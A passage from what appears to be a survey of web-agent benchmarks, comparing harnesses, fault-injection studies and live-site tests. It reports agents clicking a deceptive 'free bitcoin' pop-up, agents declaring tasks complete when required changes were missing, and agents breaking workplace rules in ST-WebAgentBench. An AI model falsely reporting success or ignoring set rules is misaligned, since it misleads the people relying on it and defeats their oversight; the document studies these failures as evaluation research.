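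Faulty tasks make the problem worse. Miyai and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of WebArena's tasks have unclear instructions or scoring errors, which would limit even a perfect agent to about 80%. If no agent can pass those tasks, an agent that scores 73.6% overall passes 92% of the others and is already near the ceiling. A context effect of −0.8 in log-odds would then lower its overall score by about 7 points. A researcher who ignored the faulty tasks would expect the same effect to lower the score by 18 points, and could mistake a large effect for a small one.

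WebArena-Verified, a corrected edition of the same 812 tasks, leaves models more room to improve. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) gives 73.9% for its own best model, NorthCUA-Pro. Among general-purpose models, Kimi-K3 scored 71.6%, Qwen3.8-Max 66.8%, GLM-5.3-Flash 65.8% and Qwen3.7-Plus 55.3%. Qwen3.7-Plus is clearly behind the others, but the gap between the top two models is within the margin of error.

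NorthCUA-Pro passed 84.0% of the forum tasks, 83.0% of the store administration tasks and more than 70% of the tasks in each of the other single-site groups. If the groups are the same size as in the original WebArena, it passed at most about 56% of the tasks that span several sites. Those tasks may be the most useful in the suite for testing strong agents, but there are too few of them to measure small differences between agents.

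WebArena-Pro, Kerboua and colleagues' harder successor to WebArena, has 300 new tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol in the Codex harness and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code both scored 62.3%, and Kimi 3.1 Pro in OpenCode scored 60.7%. All three systems have plenty of room to improve, but 300 tasks are too few to rank systems with scores this close.

### Scores for a model and a harness together

OpAgent's 71.6% comes from a system that combines Gemini 3 Pro with a Qwen model that Guo and colleagues trained on web tasks. The system divides the work among a planner, a component that finds the right element on the page, one that checks for mistakes and one that summarises. Its prompts also contain tips about particular sites. The trained Qwen model alone reached 38.1%, counting a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeded.

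ColorBrowserAgent also depends on its harness, which gives the model knowledge about each site and condenses the record of earlier steps. The agent passed 87.4% of the forum tasks but only 55.9% of the map tasks, where an earlier system had reached 64.2%.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, argue that an agent's performance belongs to its model and harness together. The clearest evidence for this on WebArena's sites comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *WEB$HELL*. They ran GPT-5.6 Luna on WebArena-Verified through four interfaces:

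| Interface | What the model works with | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch-then-Explore | Cleaned page text, stored in files | 26.4% |
| CLI-Anything Browser | Commands that search the accessibility tree | 57.5% |
| Hybrid | Search, browser and stored files together | 57.8% |
| Web$hell | Labelled pieces of information linked to the actions they allow | 67.9% |

The best and the worst differ by 1.8 in log-odds, more than twice the effect of the awkward calendar in the earlier example. Fetch-then-Explore was a poor fit for these tasks because cleaned text often leaves out buttons and input fields, but leaving it out still leaves a 10-point gap. Kim and colleagues also tried adding stored files to the hybrid's search and browser tools. In that trial, on 100 of the tasks, the hybrid did worse because the model often found the relevant text without the controls it needed.

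The step limit can affect an agent's score as much as a new component does. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested agents on WebArena's four main sites. When they raised the limit from 10 steps to 15, a plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash improved from 41.4% to 45.4% overall, and from 48.7% to 57.1% on store administration. Three systems that added memory or reusable skills scored between 39.3% and 41.0% at 10 steps, no better than the plain agent, and used more text on average.

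This complicates the usual explanation of agents' progress on WebArena. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard*, scores rose to 61.7% because of harnesses that separate planning, action and memory. Such designs may have helped older models more than they help current ones, which can do more of the planning themselves. Hajimiri and colleagues tested only three add-ons, though, and few WebArena tasks require an agent to remember anything from earlier tasks.

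They also ran three models in all four harnesses, so the effects of model and harness can be roughly compared. In log-odds, the model accounts for about 84% of the variation among the twelve average scores and the harness for about 14%. Bulut found almost the same split for coding agents. These shares depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. One of the three models was much weaker than the others, while the four harnesses were variations on one basic agent. Including Kim and colleagues' interfaces would give the harness a larger share.

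A study that compares deployment settings has to use the same harness in each one. Suppose an agent passes 90% of tasks on a demo site with a limit of 30 steps, and 60% on WebArena with a limit of 10. The lower limit could explain much of the difference. Less obviously, an agent given tips for WebArena's shop may do worse on a new site because it has no tips for that site, even if the new site is no harder.

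Tasks also need to be run more than once. Hajimiri and colleagues' plain agent with Gemini 3 Flash passed 42.3% of the shopping tasks in all three runs and 54.0% in at least one. The result therefore varied between runs for about one task in eight, even though the model, harness and site were the same.

### Harder tasks on the same sites

WebChoreArena tests agents on WebArena's websites with harder tasks. Miyai and colleagues spent more than 300 hours writing 532 tasks for the shop, administration portal, forum and GitLab copy. The tasks are more tedious than unusual, such as adding up the comments on the top 40 forum posts, or reading pricing rules on one page and applying them to an order on another.

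GPT-4o had scored 42.8% on WebArena. On the new tasks it scored 6.8% in AgentOccam, a harness designed for WebArena, and 3.4% in BrowserGym, a general harness. The table gives success rates for all five models, with separate figures for the 65 tasks that span several sites.

| Model | AgentOccam, all tasks | BrowserGym, all tasks | AgentOccam, several sites | BrowserGym, several sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
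| GPT-4o | 6.8% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.5% | 23.1% | 7.7% | 30.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.1% | 37.4% | 3.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.5% | 36.8% | 12.3% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 48.3% | 21.5% | 35.4% |

Score gaps between models had almost disappeared on the original WebArena tasks, but they returned on the new ones. In BrowserGym, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had similar scores on the original tasks but scored 23%, 37% and 48% on the new ones. Both sets of tasks use the same sites, so extra realism can't explain the wider gaps.

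The final tasks may be especially hard for Claude models, however, which could distort the ranking. Miyai and colleagues tested early task ideas on an agent that used Claude and refined the ideas according to where it failed.

In BrowserGym, GPT-4o reached the page it needed in 81.1% of the shopping tasks but completed only 4.3% of them. On the other three sites, it reached the right page in 56% to 66% of tasks and completed at most 5.5%. Most of these failures came after it had reached the right page, so a demo test that only required finding a page would have missed their cause. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right page at least as often as GPT-5 on all four sites, yet completed fewer tasks on each.

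The choice of harness can also change which model looks better. Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 14 points in BrowserGym and by 8 in AgentOccam, but their ranking on tasks that span several sites reversed from one harness to the other. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 38.5% of those tasks in BrowserGym and 3.1% in AgentOccam, possibly in part because AgentOccam has no actions for opening or switching tabs. A researcher who used only AgentOccam could easily have concluded that the model can't work across sites.

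ColorBrowserAgent also lost its advantage on WebChoreArena, where it scored 47.9%, about the same as GPT-5 in the much simpler BrowserGym harness. Its 71.2% on WebArena was therefore a poor guide to how it would do on harder tasks, even on the same websites.

Eight students completed only 50.2% of WebChoreArena's tasks, mostly because they missed instructions or miscounted, and GPT-5 did about as well. A low score can therefore reflect limited patience or attention as much as limited skill with websites. Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. When Miyai and colleagues set GPT-5's reasoning effort to low on a sample of 102 tasks, its success on those that mainly required memory fell from 44.4% to 5.6%.

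### WebDS: new tasks and mostly new sites

*WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop. The benchmark has 870 data analysis tasks on 29 websites, including the US Centers for Disease Control site and the Federal Reserve's economic database. A typical task is to find figures on one site, calculate an average and post the result on a forum. According to the paper's introduction, GPT-4o in the Browser Use harness scored 81.1% on WebVoyager and 13.2% on WebDS. However, the detailed results list 12.9% on WebDS for GPT-4o and 13.2% for a Qwen model in the same harness.

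This comparison is looser than WebChoreArena's. The WebVoyager score comes from Browser Use's developers, and the paper elsewhere gives it as 81.9% or 89%. The two benchmarks also use different sites, tasks and scoring. Hsu and colleagues changed the harness too, adding tools for reading and analysing data files. Those tools should have helped on WebDS, so the drop is real, but it has several possible causes.

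The number of steps is probably not the only reason for the low scores on WebDS. GPT-4o in Browser Use scored only 21.9% on the easiest tasks, which use one site and need no special tools. Unfamiliar sites can't fully explain the low scores either. AgentOccam fell from 45.7% on WebArena to 4.8% on WebDS, and it scored just 2.2% on a small group of tasks that includes WebArena's own shop.

The harness greatly affected scores here too. GPT-4o completed 1.0% of WebDS tasks in WebArena's original harness, 4.8% in AgentOccam and 12.9% in Browser Use. With GPT-5.1, Browser Use reached 22.2%. Six people with data science experience completed about 90% of the tasks they tried, so impossible tasks don't explain the low scores.

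### REAL: between a demo site and a full copy

In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built imitations of 11 well-known services, including Airbnb, Amazon, Gmail and Uber, and wrote 112 tasks for them. In one task, the agent has to book the last place the user stayed in London with a rating of at least 4.5 stars, then send the landlord a message about the earlier visit.

The sites look like the originals and have many linked pages, but they work more like demo sites. They use invented data and fixed dates, have no CAPTCHAs, and start with the agent logged in. The browser stores all changes, whereas WebArena's shop and GitLab copy have their own databases. A program compares the stored data before and after the task, which makes it easy to see exactly what the agent changed.

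REAL also has settings that a full copy of a site lacks. Researchers can slow down the imitation Uber, make its search for a driver fail, or hide the labels that describe a page's controls in the accessibility tree. They can therefore change one thing at a time, as in WebPageBench, but on a more complete site. REAL leaves tasks that span several services to future work.

REAL's simpler sites were still hard for agents at launch. The best model in its standard harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41.1%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 38.4% and GPT-4o at 14.3%. People completed 96.4% of the tasks within three minutes per task, compared with 78% on WebArena.

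A high score on WebArena doesn't guarantee a high score on REAL. OpenAI's computer-using agent, the system behind Operator, scored 58.1% on WebArena but 7.1% on REAL, half of GPT-4o's score in REAL's standard harness. A result that low suggests that the agent was poorly connected to the test, though the sites may also have lowered its score.

### How realistic WebArena is

Zhou and colleagues describe most of their sites as "virtually identical to their open-web counterparts". This is a fair description of the software, but a less accurate one of what a visitor to the web encounters. WebArena has no pop-ups, cookie notices, advertisements, bot checks or other users, and its content is a fixed snapshot.

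WebArena also has only one shop, one forum and one code host, so it can't show whether an agent has learned to shop online or only to use this Magento store. Kerboua and colleagues address this with 20 applications in six categories, including email, accounting, design and travel. Some do the same job in different ways. For example, two store files but organise folders and permissions differently, so researchers can check whether an agent that can use one can also use the other.

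Even a fixed copy can break. Miyai and colleagues report that WebArena's map stopped returning search results in April 2025. Their study and one by Hajimiri and colleagues both left the map out, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those for all 812 tasks. The map was a weak test even when it worked. One task asks for all international airports within 30 km of a museum, but the map's search can't produce that list, so agents named the airports from memory.

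Defenders of self-hosted copies reply that nobody can measure progress without repeatable tests. Zhou and colleagues avoided live sites because bot checks and changing content would make it unfair to compare agents tested at different times. Miyai and colleagues add that some tasks have no fixed answer on a live site. If an agent has to count the reviews in a whole category, the correct number may change before anyone checks the agent's answer.

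Repeatable tasks make it easier to compare agents over time. Scores have risen from 14% to over 70% on the same tasks, and this improvement would have been less clear if the test's content had kept changing. But repeatability doesn't make a score an accurate estimate of how often an agent would succeed on other websites, and it lets developers tune their agents to the public tasks.

Miyai and colleagues wrote 70 similar chores for real websites and ran three of the models on them to see how far the results hold outside the copies. GPT-4o completed 5.7% (3.4% on the copies), Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.3% (36.8%) and GPT-5 31.4% (48.3%). The models ranked in the same order, although only five tasks separated the top two on the real sites. The success rates matched poorly, with GPT-5's falling by 17 points. Many of the real sites blocked the agents, so part of that gap doesn't reflect the models' ability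 to do chores.

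## Experiments that add real-world faults to clean test sites

GPT-5 did worse on real websites than on WebArena's copies, but the real sites and the copies differ in too many ways to tell why. Fault experiments estimate the effect of real-world conditions more directly. Researchers add one disturbance, such as a failed page load or a pop-up, to a working test site and measure how much the same agent's success rate drops on the same tasks.

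### WAREX: faults between the browser and the site

*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) inserts faults without changing the code of the agent or the website. It uses a proxy, a program that relays all traffic between the browser and the site. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy keeps separate encrypted connections to the browser and the site, and decrypts each message in between. It can then pass on the site's response unchanged, delay it or replace it. Testers choose which pages to disturb and when, such as on the first visit, on every third visit or at random.

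The main experiment used three faults:

- **Network error:** the proxy waits 10 seconds and then shows an error page instead of the page the agent requested.
- **Server error:** the proxy returns the common "500" error, as if the site's server had failed.
- **Script delay:** the proxy holds back some of the page's JavaScript, the code that makes buttons and menus work, for 10 seconds.

Kara and colleagues hoped that agents would refresh the page, as a person usually would. They tested GPT-4o on WebArena without its map, on REAL's imitations of well-known services and on WebVoyager's live websites, using a different harness for each. The proxy alone did not lower success. The table shows success rates, with the change in percentage points and in log-odds in brackets.

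| Benchmark | Tasks | No added fault | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 660 | 12.4% | 3.7% (−8.7; −1.3) | 5.3% (−7.1; −0.9) |
| REAL | 112 | 17.0% | 4.5% (−12.5; −1.5) | 7.1% (−9.9; −1.0) |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 42% | 2% (−40; −3.6) | 30% (−12; −0.5) |

In percentage points, server errors did the most harm on WebVoyager, which uses live sites, and the least on WebArena. In log-odds, they did the least harm on WebVoyager. These results don't show whether server errors matter more or less on live sites. The ranking depends on the scale, chance could explain the difference between WebArena and WebVoyager on both scales, and REAL has too few tasks to settle the question.

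Network errors did the most harm on WebVoyager on either scale, by a margin too large to be chance. Most of the 40-point drop there came from a gap in the agent's instructions, so the live websites were probably not the reason. WebVoyager's harness sends the agent to Google when a page fails, which doesn't help if the connection itself seems broken. When Kara and colleagues added an instruction to refresh the page instead, success under network errors rose from 2% to 41%, almost the rate without errors. The same instruction raised WebArena's rate only from 3.7% to 7.1%, and REAL's fell from 4.5% to 3.6%, a difference of one task.

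Agents on WebArena tended to give up. Network errors cut their average number of steps from 12.6 to 3.2, and the new instruction raised it only to 6.4.

Delaying five scripts per task had almost no effect on success on WebVoyager but lowered it on WebArena and REAL. Kara and colleagues point out that WebVoyager's live sites load many more scripts, so five make up a smaller share of the page. If this explains the difference, the simpler sites exaggerated the effect of the fault. However, the agents also used different software to control the browser, which may explain some of the difference. Delays of more than 5 seconds hurt the agents on WebArena and REAL, while the WebVoyager agent coped with delays of up to about 30 seconds.

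### A pop-up offering free bitcoin

Kara and colleagues also used the proxy to add a deceptive pop-up to all 112 REAL tasks. The pop-up offered free bitcoin and had a large green button that led to an unrelated prank website.

| Model | Reported at the start that the task was impossible | Clicked the button |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 15 (13%) | 97 (87%) |
| GPT-4o | 3 (3%) | 109 (97%) |
| GPT-OSS | 2 (2%) | 110 (98%) |

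After clicking, some agents realised they were on the wrong site and tried to leave, while others carried on with the task there. One agent that was supposed to be shopping on REAL's imitation of Amazon typed "laptop" into the prank site's search box.

The two outcomes add up to 112 for every model, so no agent found a third option, such as closing the pop-up. Kara and colleagues treated giving up at once as the right response, and report that agents usually responded correctly to harmless pop-ups that had a close button. The click rates therefore show how rarely these models abandon a task when the only way forward looks suspicious. The same models would probably click less often if they could dismiss the offer.

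### Strong and weak agents under the same faults

The three WAREX benchmarks differ in their sites, tasks and harnesses, so comparing them is a poor way to test whether the starting score alone affects how much faults lower it. A better test gives the same tasks and faults to agents of different ability. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does this with 519 tasks on seven self-hosted sites. Its benchmark, BreakingWeb, runs each task once on the normal site and once with a change that a competent user could notice and work around. The changes include slow responses, near-identical products, mislabelled fields and messages that falsely report success.

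The table shows the results for six agents that read pages as text and three that see only screenshots.

| Agent | Normal site | Changed site | Points lost | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 27.6 | −1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 20.6 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 26.2 | −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 22.9 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 22.2 | −1.0 |
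| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 17.9 | −1.0 |
| Opus 4.7, screenshots only | 33.7% | 15.8% | 17.9 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, screenshots only | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, screenshots only | 10.2% | 5.6% | 4.6 | −0.7 |

The largest loss in points is six times the smallest, but the largest change in log-odds is less than twice the smallest. The logistic model predicts roughly this pattern if the faults are about equally disruptive for every agent. GPT-5.4 lost 4.6 points with screenshots and 26.2 with text, mostly because the screenshot agent's score on the normal sites was already so low that it had few points to lose. The remaining difference in log-odds could easily be chance, because the screenshot agent passed only about 53 tasks on the normal sites and 29 on the changed ones.

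*AndroidReality* (2026), a similar test on phones, also warns about floor effects, but its example is a model that began at 43.1%. From there, an effect of −1 in log-odds would still have lowered its score by 21 points, so the model's unusually small drop probably reflects some real robustness.

People coped better than agents with BreakingWeb's changes. On a subset of 140 tasks, their first-attempt success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4%. This is a change of −0.5 in log-odds, although the 95% interval runs from about −1.0 to 0.

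The agents that read text usually failed because they stopped before the task was complete, not because they could not use the page. In 75% of the failures that Yin and colleagues classified, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return and received a forged success message. It stopped at step 5 without checking the order's status.

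Yin and colleagues also report that on the changed sites, agents that read text failed 49% of the tasks they had solved on the normal sites. This overstates the damage. GPT-5.4 mini failed 68% of the tasks it had solved, which alone would have lowered its success rate by about 22.5 points, but the rate fell by only 17.9 points because it also passed some tasks it had failed on the normal sites. The faults are unlikely to have helped it with those tasks, so some of the gains and losses must come from ordinary variation between runs.

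The harness also matters. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents with 42 kinds of interface disturbance, and relative drops in success ranged from 13.8% to 78.6%. Six of the agents used GPT-5.5, so differences between models are unlikely to explain most of this range. Each run had a limit of 10 steps, so a pop-up that takes two steps to close uses a fifth of them. In BreakingWeb, which allows 40 steps, the same pop-up would use a twentieth.

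### StressWeb: six disturbances on ten generated sites

In *StressWeb*, AI agents generated ten websites, including a shop, an email service and a ride-hailing service, and people checked them. Eight models attempted 149 tasks on the clean sites and again under each of six disturbances. Scores are the share of checkpoints passed, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. An agent can score well without finishing many tasks, so these scores can't be compared with the success rates above. The average score on the clean sites was about 54%.

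| Disturbance | What changes | Average score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy code | Hidden decoys and broken-up text in the page's code | 49.8% | 4 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing sometimes do nothing | 46.1% | 8 |
| Distorted layout | Elements move, rotate or change size | 45.8% | 8 |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupt the task | 43.0% | 11 |
| Double click, with a notice | Some buttons need two clicks, and the page says so | 31.3% | 23 |
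| Double click, without a notice | The same, but the agent has to work it out | 26.2% | 28 |

The human testers passed every checkpoint in all seven settings. Some agents got stuck in loops under the unexplained double-click rule, and one repeated the same action 92 times in a row.

The ranking shows which broken assumptions agents handle worst, but not which problems will cause the most failures on real websites. Few websites require a double click to follow a link or confirm a form, while pop-ups are common. The results also depend on how severe the researchers made each disturbance. They gave each action a 35% chance of failing. People needed an average of seven actions on the clean sites, and at that failure rate about 95% of seven-action tasks would include at least one failure.

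StressWeb tests one disturbance at a time, but a real visit may combine several. Yin and colleagues tested near-identical products together with false success messages on 60 tasks. They found no reliable evidence that the combination did more or less harm than the sum of the two separate effects. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to 14.4 points, so a sizeable interaction remains possible.

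### SkillShift-Bench: sites that change after an agent has learned them

Websites also change over time, which may be especially a problem for agents that reuse procedures saved from earlier tasks. *SkillShift-Bench* measures this with 355 tasks on self-hosted copies of GitLab, Magento and WordPress. Agents first learned skills, such as a sequence of clicks for a common job, on one version of a site. They then attempted equivalent tasks on the same version and on one with a software update or a new visual theme. *SkillShift-Bench* tested agents in both settings with and without two further disturbances: changes to the page's layout and code, and dialog boxes that blocked the agent's actions.

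The table gives success rates averaged over four ways of learning skills.

| Site | No added disturbance | Changed layout and code | Blocking dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version on which the agent learned | 46.4% | 41.1% | 22.0% |
| Updated version or new theme | 35.5% | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The update alone lowered scores by 10.9 points, and changes to layout and code lowered them by another 5 or 6. Dialogs lowered scores far more, by 24.4 points on the original version and 20.2 on the updated one. Although the drop in points was smaller after the update, the effect in log-odds was −1.1 on both versions.

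The researchers interpret the drop after an update as a sign that learned skills are hard to carry out when a site changes, but their measurements suggest that this explains only a small part of the drop. One method, ASI, lost 11.8 points after the update, but it used a saved skill only about once in every ten tasks on the updated sites. About 14% of those attempts failed, so failed skills affected only 1% or 2% of tasks. SkillWeaver used skills much more often and lost 17.3 points, even though only 2% of its attempts to use them failed. The updated sites may be harder, or the agents may have coped less well with them for other reasons. Running an agent with no saved skills on both versions would help to separate these explanations.

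### ST-WebAgentBench: counting only completions that follow the rules

Real workplaces also have rules about how an agent may do its job. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attaches 3,057 rules to 375 tasks on WebArena's GitLab copy and store administration site and on SuiteCRM, which manages customer records. A rule might require an agent to ask before deleting a record, or forbid it to invent missing information. The agents received the rules with every page.

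Three agents that used GPT-4o completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Both figures come from the same runs, so the 9.3-point drop reflects a stricter definition of success, not the effect of a fault. To find out whether the rules made the tasks harder, researchers would have to run the same tasks without them.

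WebVoyager's agent completed 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% within the rules. Levy and colleagues attribute the small gap between these two scores to how rarely the agent got far enough for the rules to matter, so a small gap doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is careful.

The share of tasks completed without breaking a rule fell from 18.2% with one active rule to 7.1% with five or more, while the overall completion rate hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that agents lack a robust way to handle several constraints at once. But the decline is close to what one would expect if each rule were just as hard to follow in a group as alone. With one rule, about 75% of completed tasks complied. If agents had the same independent chance of obeying each of five rules, about 24% of completed tasks would comply with all of them, for a success rate of roughly 6%.

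### From a measured drop to an expected loss

A fault experiment estimates how much worse an agent does when a fault occurs. A company that wants to know how much success it will lose in practice also needs to know how often the fault occurs. If *f* is the share of tasks affected, then

expected loss = *f* × (success without the fault − success with the fault)

If a network error affected 10 of every 1,000 tasks, an agent with the success rates that Kara and colleagues measured on WebVoyager would complete 42% of the 990 unaffected tasks and 2% of the other ten, or about 416 in total. Without network errors, it would complete 420. The error lowers the success rate by 40 points on the tasks it affects, but by only 0.4 points overall (40 × 0.01).

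If blocking dialogs appeared in 30% of tasks and caused the 24.4-point loss measured on SkillShift-Bench's original sites, the expected loss would be 7.3 points. The dialogs have a smaller effect than the network error in the experiments, but the company's expected loss from them would be 18 times as large. The frequencies in both examples are invented, and few of these studies report real ones. Kara and colleagues describe the faults they study as common and cite research from 2005 to 2011, but do not estimate how often a web agent would encounter them today.

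Researchers outside web testing set fault frequencies in several ways. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), which tests agents that work on computer networks, deliberately sets the fault rate above realistic levels. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a fixed mix in which 30% of inserted faults are timeouts and 25% are server errors. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) takes the most promising approach, matching its mix of faults to recorded incidents in MCP, a standard way of connecting language models to outside tools. But even a realistic mix shows only how common each fault is relative to the others, and the calculation also needs the share of tasks that encounter a fault.

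The choice of faults can change a benchmark's headline result considerably. In BreakingWeb, the agents that read text lost between 17.9 and 27.6 points, but the losses fell to between 10 and 19 points when Yin and colleagues left out the three largest groups of faults. The severity of each fault also matters. Success fell steadily as the number of false success messages rose from none to three, so the drop measured with three messages can't simply be multiplied by how often a single message occurs.

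Researchers also have to convert fault frequencies per page into frequencies per task. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that longer tasks are more likely to include a fault when each step has its own chance of one. If 0.5% of page loads fail independently, about 5% of ten-page tasks and 22% of fifty-page tasks will include a failure.

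Real faults may also be concentrated in particular tasks. Sites are more likely to fail when they are busy, and a complicated checkout has more parts that can break than a page of opening hours. If so, the drop in the formula should be the average for the tasks in which the fault occurs, which may differ from the average for the whole benchmark. Success rates also don't measure how much harm a fault does. An agent that pays twice because of a slow response does much more harm than one that only fails to finish a task.

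Despite these limits, inserting faults is an efficient way to study rare ones. If a fault affects 1% of tasks, a researcher would need about 10,000 ordinary runs to see it 100 times. Inserting the fault reduces this to 200 runs, 100 with the fault and 100 without it for comparison. The website's owner could estimate how often the fault occurs from the site's logs, without running an agent.

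## Tests on live websites

Fault experiments cover only the faults that researchers think to add. Live websites also have faults that researchers didn't anticipate, along with real sign-up forms, stock that runs out and defences against bots. But researchers can't reset a live site or stop it from changing, and a test on live sites can still be easy.

### Live websites with easy tasks

By early 2025, the developers of Browser Use and Operator had each reported success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked whether agents would score as well on other live tasks. They built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 sites, and had at least two people judge each run from its screenshots and actions.

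Browser Use completed only 30.0% of these tasks and Operator 61.3%, although the two had looked about equally good on WebVoyager. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other three agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%. The best of those three was SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. Xue and colleagues write that many newer agents did worse than SeeAct, but gaps of less than three points over 300 tasks could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that those agents did no better.

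Many WebVoyager tasks can be solved with little more than a Google search. Xue and colleagues showed this with a minimal agent that writes a Google query, opens a result and looks for the answer there, without using the site in any other way. It solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks. In the main tests on Online-Mind2Web, the researchers also started each agent on the right website and told it not to use Google.

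If a Google search can solve half of the tasks, a high score is weak evidence that an agent can use a website's menus, filters and forms. A user who wants a fact, however, may not care whether the agent found it through Google.

Browser Use scored about 60 points lower on Online-Mind2Web than on WebVoyager. Both benchmarks use live websites, so realism can't explain the drop. Differences in the tasks can't explain all of it, because the scoring also differed. People scored Online-Mind2Web, while Browser Use's WebVoyager score came from a language model that often marked failed tasks as successful when the agent reported success.

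Xue and colleagues also sorted their tasks by the number of steps a person needs. Average success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy tasks (up to five steps) to medium ones, and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard ones (11 steps or more). Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the 83 easy tasks, and Operator completed 83.1%. On the other 217 tasks, Claude completed about 43% and Operator about 53%, as calculated from the published scores. A live test with only the easy tasks would have put Claude first, although its lead of six tasks could be due to chance.

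More than half of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filters or sorting, often because it ignored a number or date in the instruction or entered the wrong range. A small demo shop could reproduce this weakness if its designers included realistic filters. Live tests can help designers decide which features to include.

The agents scored in 2025 are now old, and HAL, a Princeton leaderboard that ranks agents on *Online Mind2Web*, has paused adding new models while its team works on measuring reliability. The 2025 scores are therefore a poor guide to what agents can do on these tasks in late 2026.

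### ClawBench: orders and bookings that never go through

Online-Mind2Web mostly tests whether agents can find things, whereas *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can buy, book and apply for things. Its 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms include ordering food, creating a meeting poll and submitting a rental application.

To do this safely, the researchers block the last step:

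1. A person completes the task and identifies the request that would commit it, such as the message a browser sends to a shop's server when the user places an order.
2. The agent attempts the same task, while software in its browser monitors all outgoing requests. Page loads, searches and sign-ins go through as usual.
3. If the browser sends a request that matches the committing one, the software saves its contents and blocks it.
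4. A language model compares the saved request and a recording of the run with the person's run, and decides whether the agent passed.

Zhang and colleagues report that the software blocked the committing request in every human run and never blocked ordinary navigation. They left out tasks that this method can't make safe, including those with several irreversible steps and those with payments that can't be blocked. They also left out tasks that require a government ID or a code sent to a phone. Because every run ends before the site responds to the order, ClawBench can't show how an agent handles a declined card or whether it orders twice.

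The blocked request is also missing from many of the successful runs. One task is to order a Pad Thai on Uber Eats with the note "no peanuts". According to the documentation for TIGER-AI-Lab's *ClawBench*, the software catches the order when the agent places it. But this task's settings contain a placeholder that no request can match. According to another part of the documentation, tasks behind a payment wall use such placeholders because the agent has no valid credit card. The missing card prevents the purchase in these tasks, and the judge has to decide from the recording whether the agent got far enough.

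Across all eight models in the paper, the software blocked a committing request in 111 of 1,224 runs. The published success rates imply about 215 passes, so at least 104 of them, nearly half, had no blocked request as evidence.

### ClawBench scores depend heavily on the harness

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, the best score in the paper. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GLM-5 24.2%. Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not completed by any model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that strong results on earlier benchmarks don't carry over to everyday tasks on live sites.

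All of these runs used the OpenClaw harness. By May 2026, TIGER-AI-Lab had published results on the same tasks with the Hermes harness. Three models appear in both sets of results.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% | +1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% | +1.6 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in Hermes, 61.4%. The documentation still gave 33.3% as the top score, although its results table contained these higher figures. Changes to the websites between the two sets of runs could explain some of the increase, but all three models improved greatly, and the harness is the most likely reason. OpenClaw therefore probably caused much of the gap that Zhang and colleagues attribute to live websites.

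GPT-5.4's runs are the clearest example. In OpenClaw, its median run sent no web requests, so it never loaded a page in at least half of the tasks. Its score of 6.5% is therefore almost no evidence of how well the model handles live websites.

The judge's verdicts on GPT-5.4 are also unreliable. Zhang and colleagues report that the judge agreed with a human reviewer on 85% of the model's runs. Agreement was high because both failed nearly every run. The judge passed 10 runs, the human passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so they did not pass any of the same runs. For Sonnet 4.6, where passes were more common, the judge and the human each passed roughly 50 runs, and 47 of those were the same.

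TIGER-AI-Lab has since added a second set of 130 tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 in Hermes has the highest score, 44.6%. Its score drops to 24.6% under a stricter rule that fails a run when the blocked request is ambiguous. GLM-5.1 passed 45 of these tasks in Hermes and none in OpenClaw, where it never sent a matching final request. Such a large difference suggests a technical fault.

The documentation also states that repeated runs of a model score within two points of each other. However, the model it offers for checking this passed 3 of 129 tasks, and a score so close to zero has little room to vary.

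### Why agents failed on ClawBench

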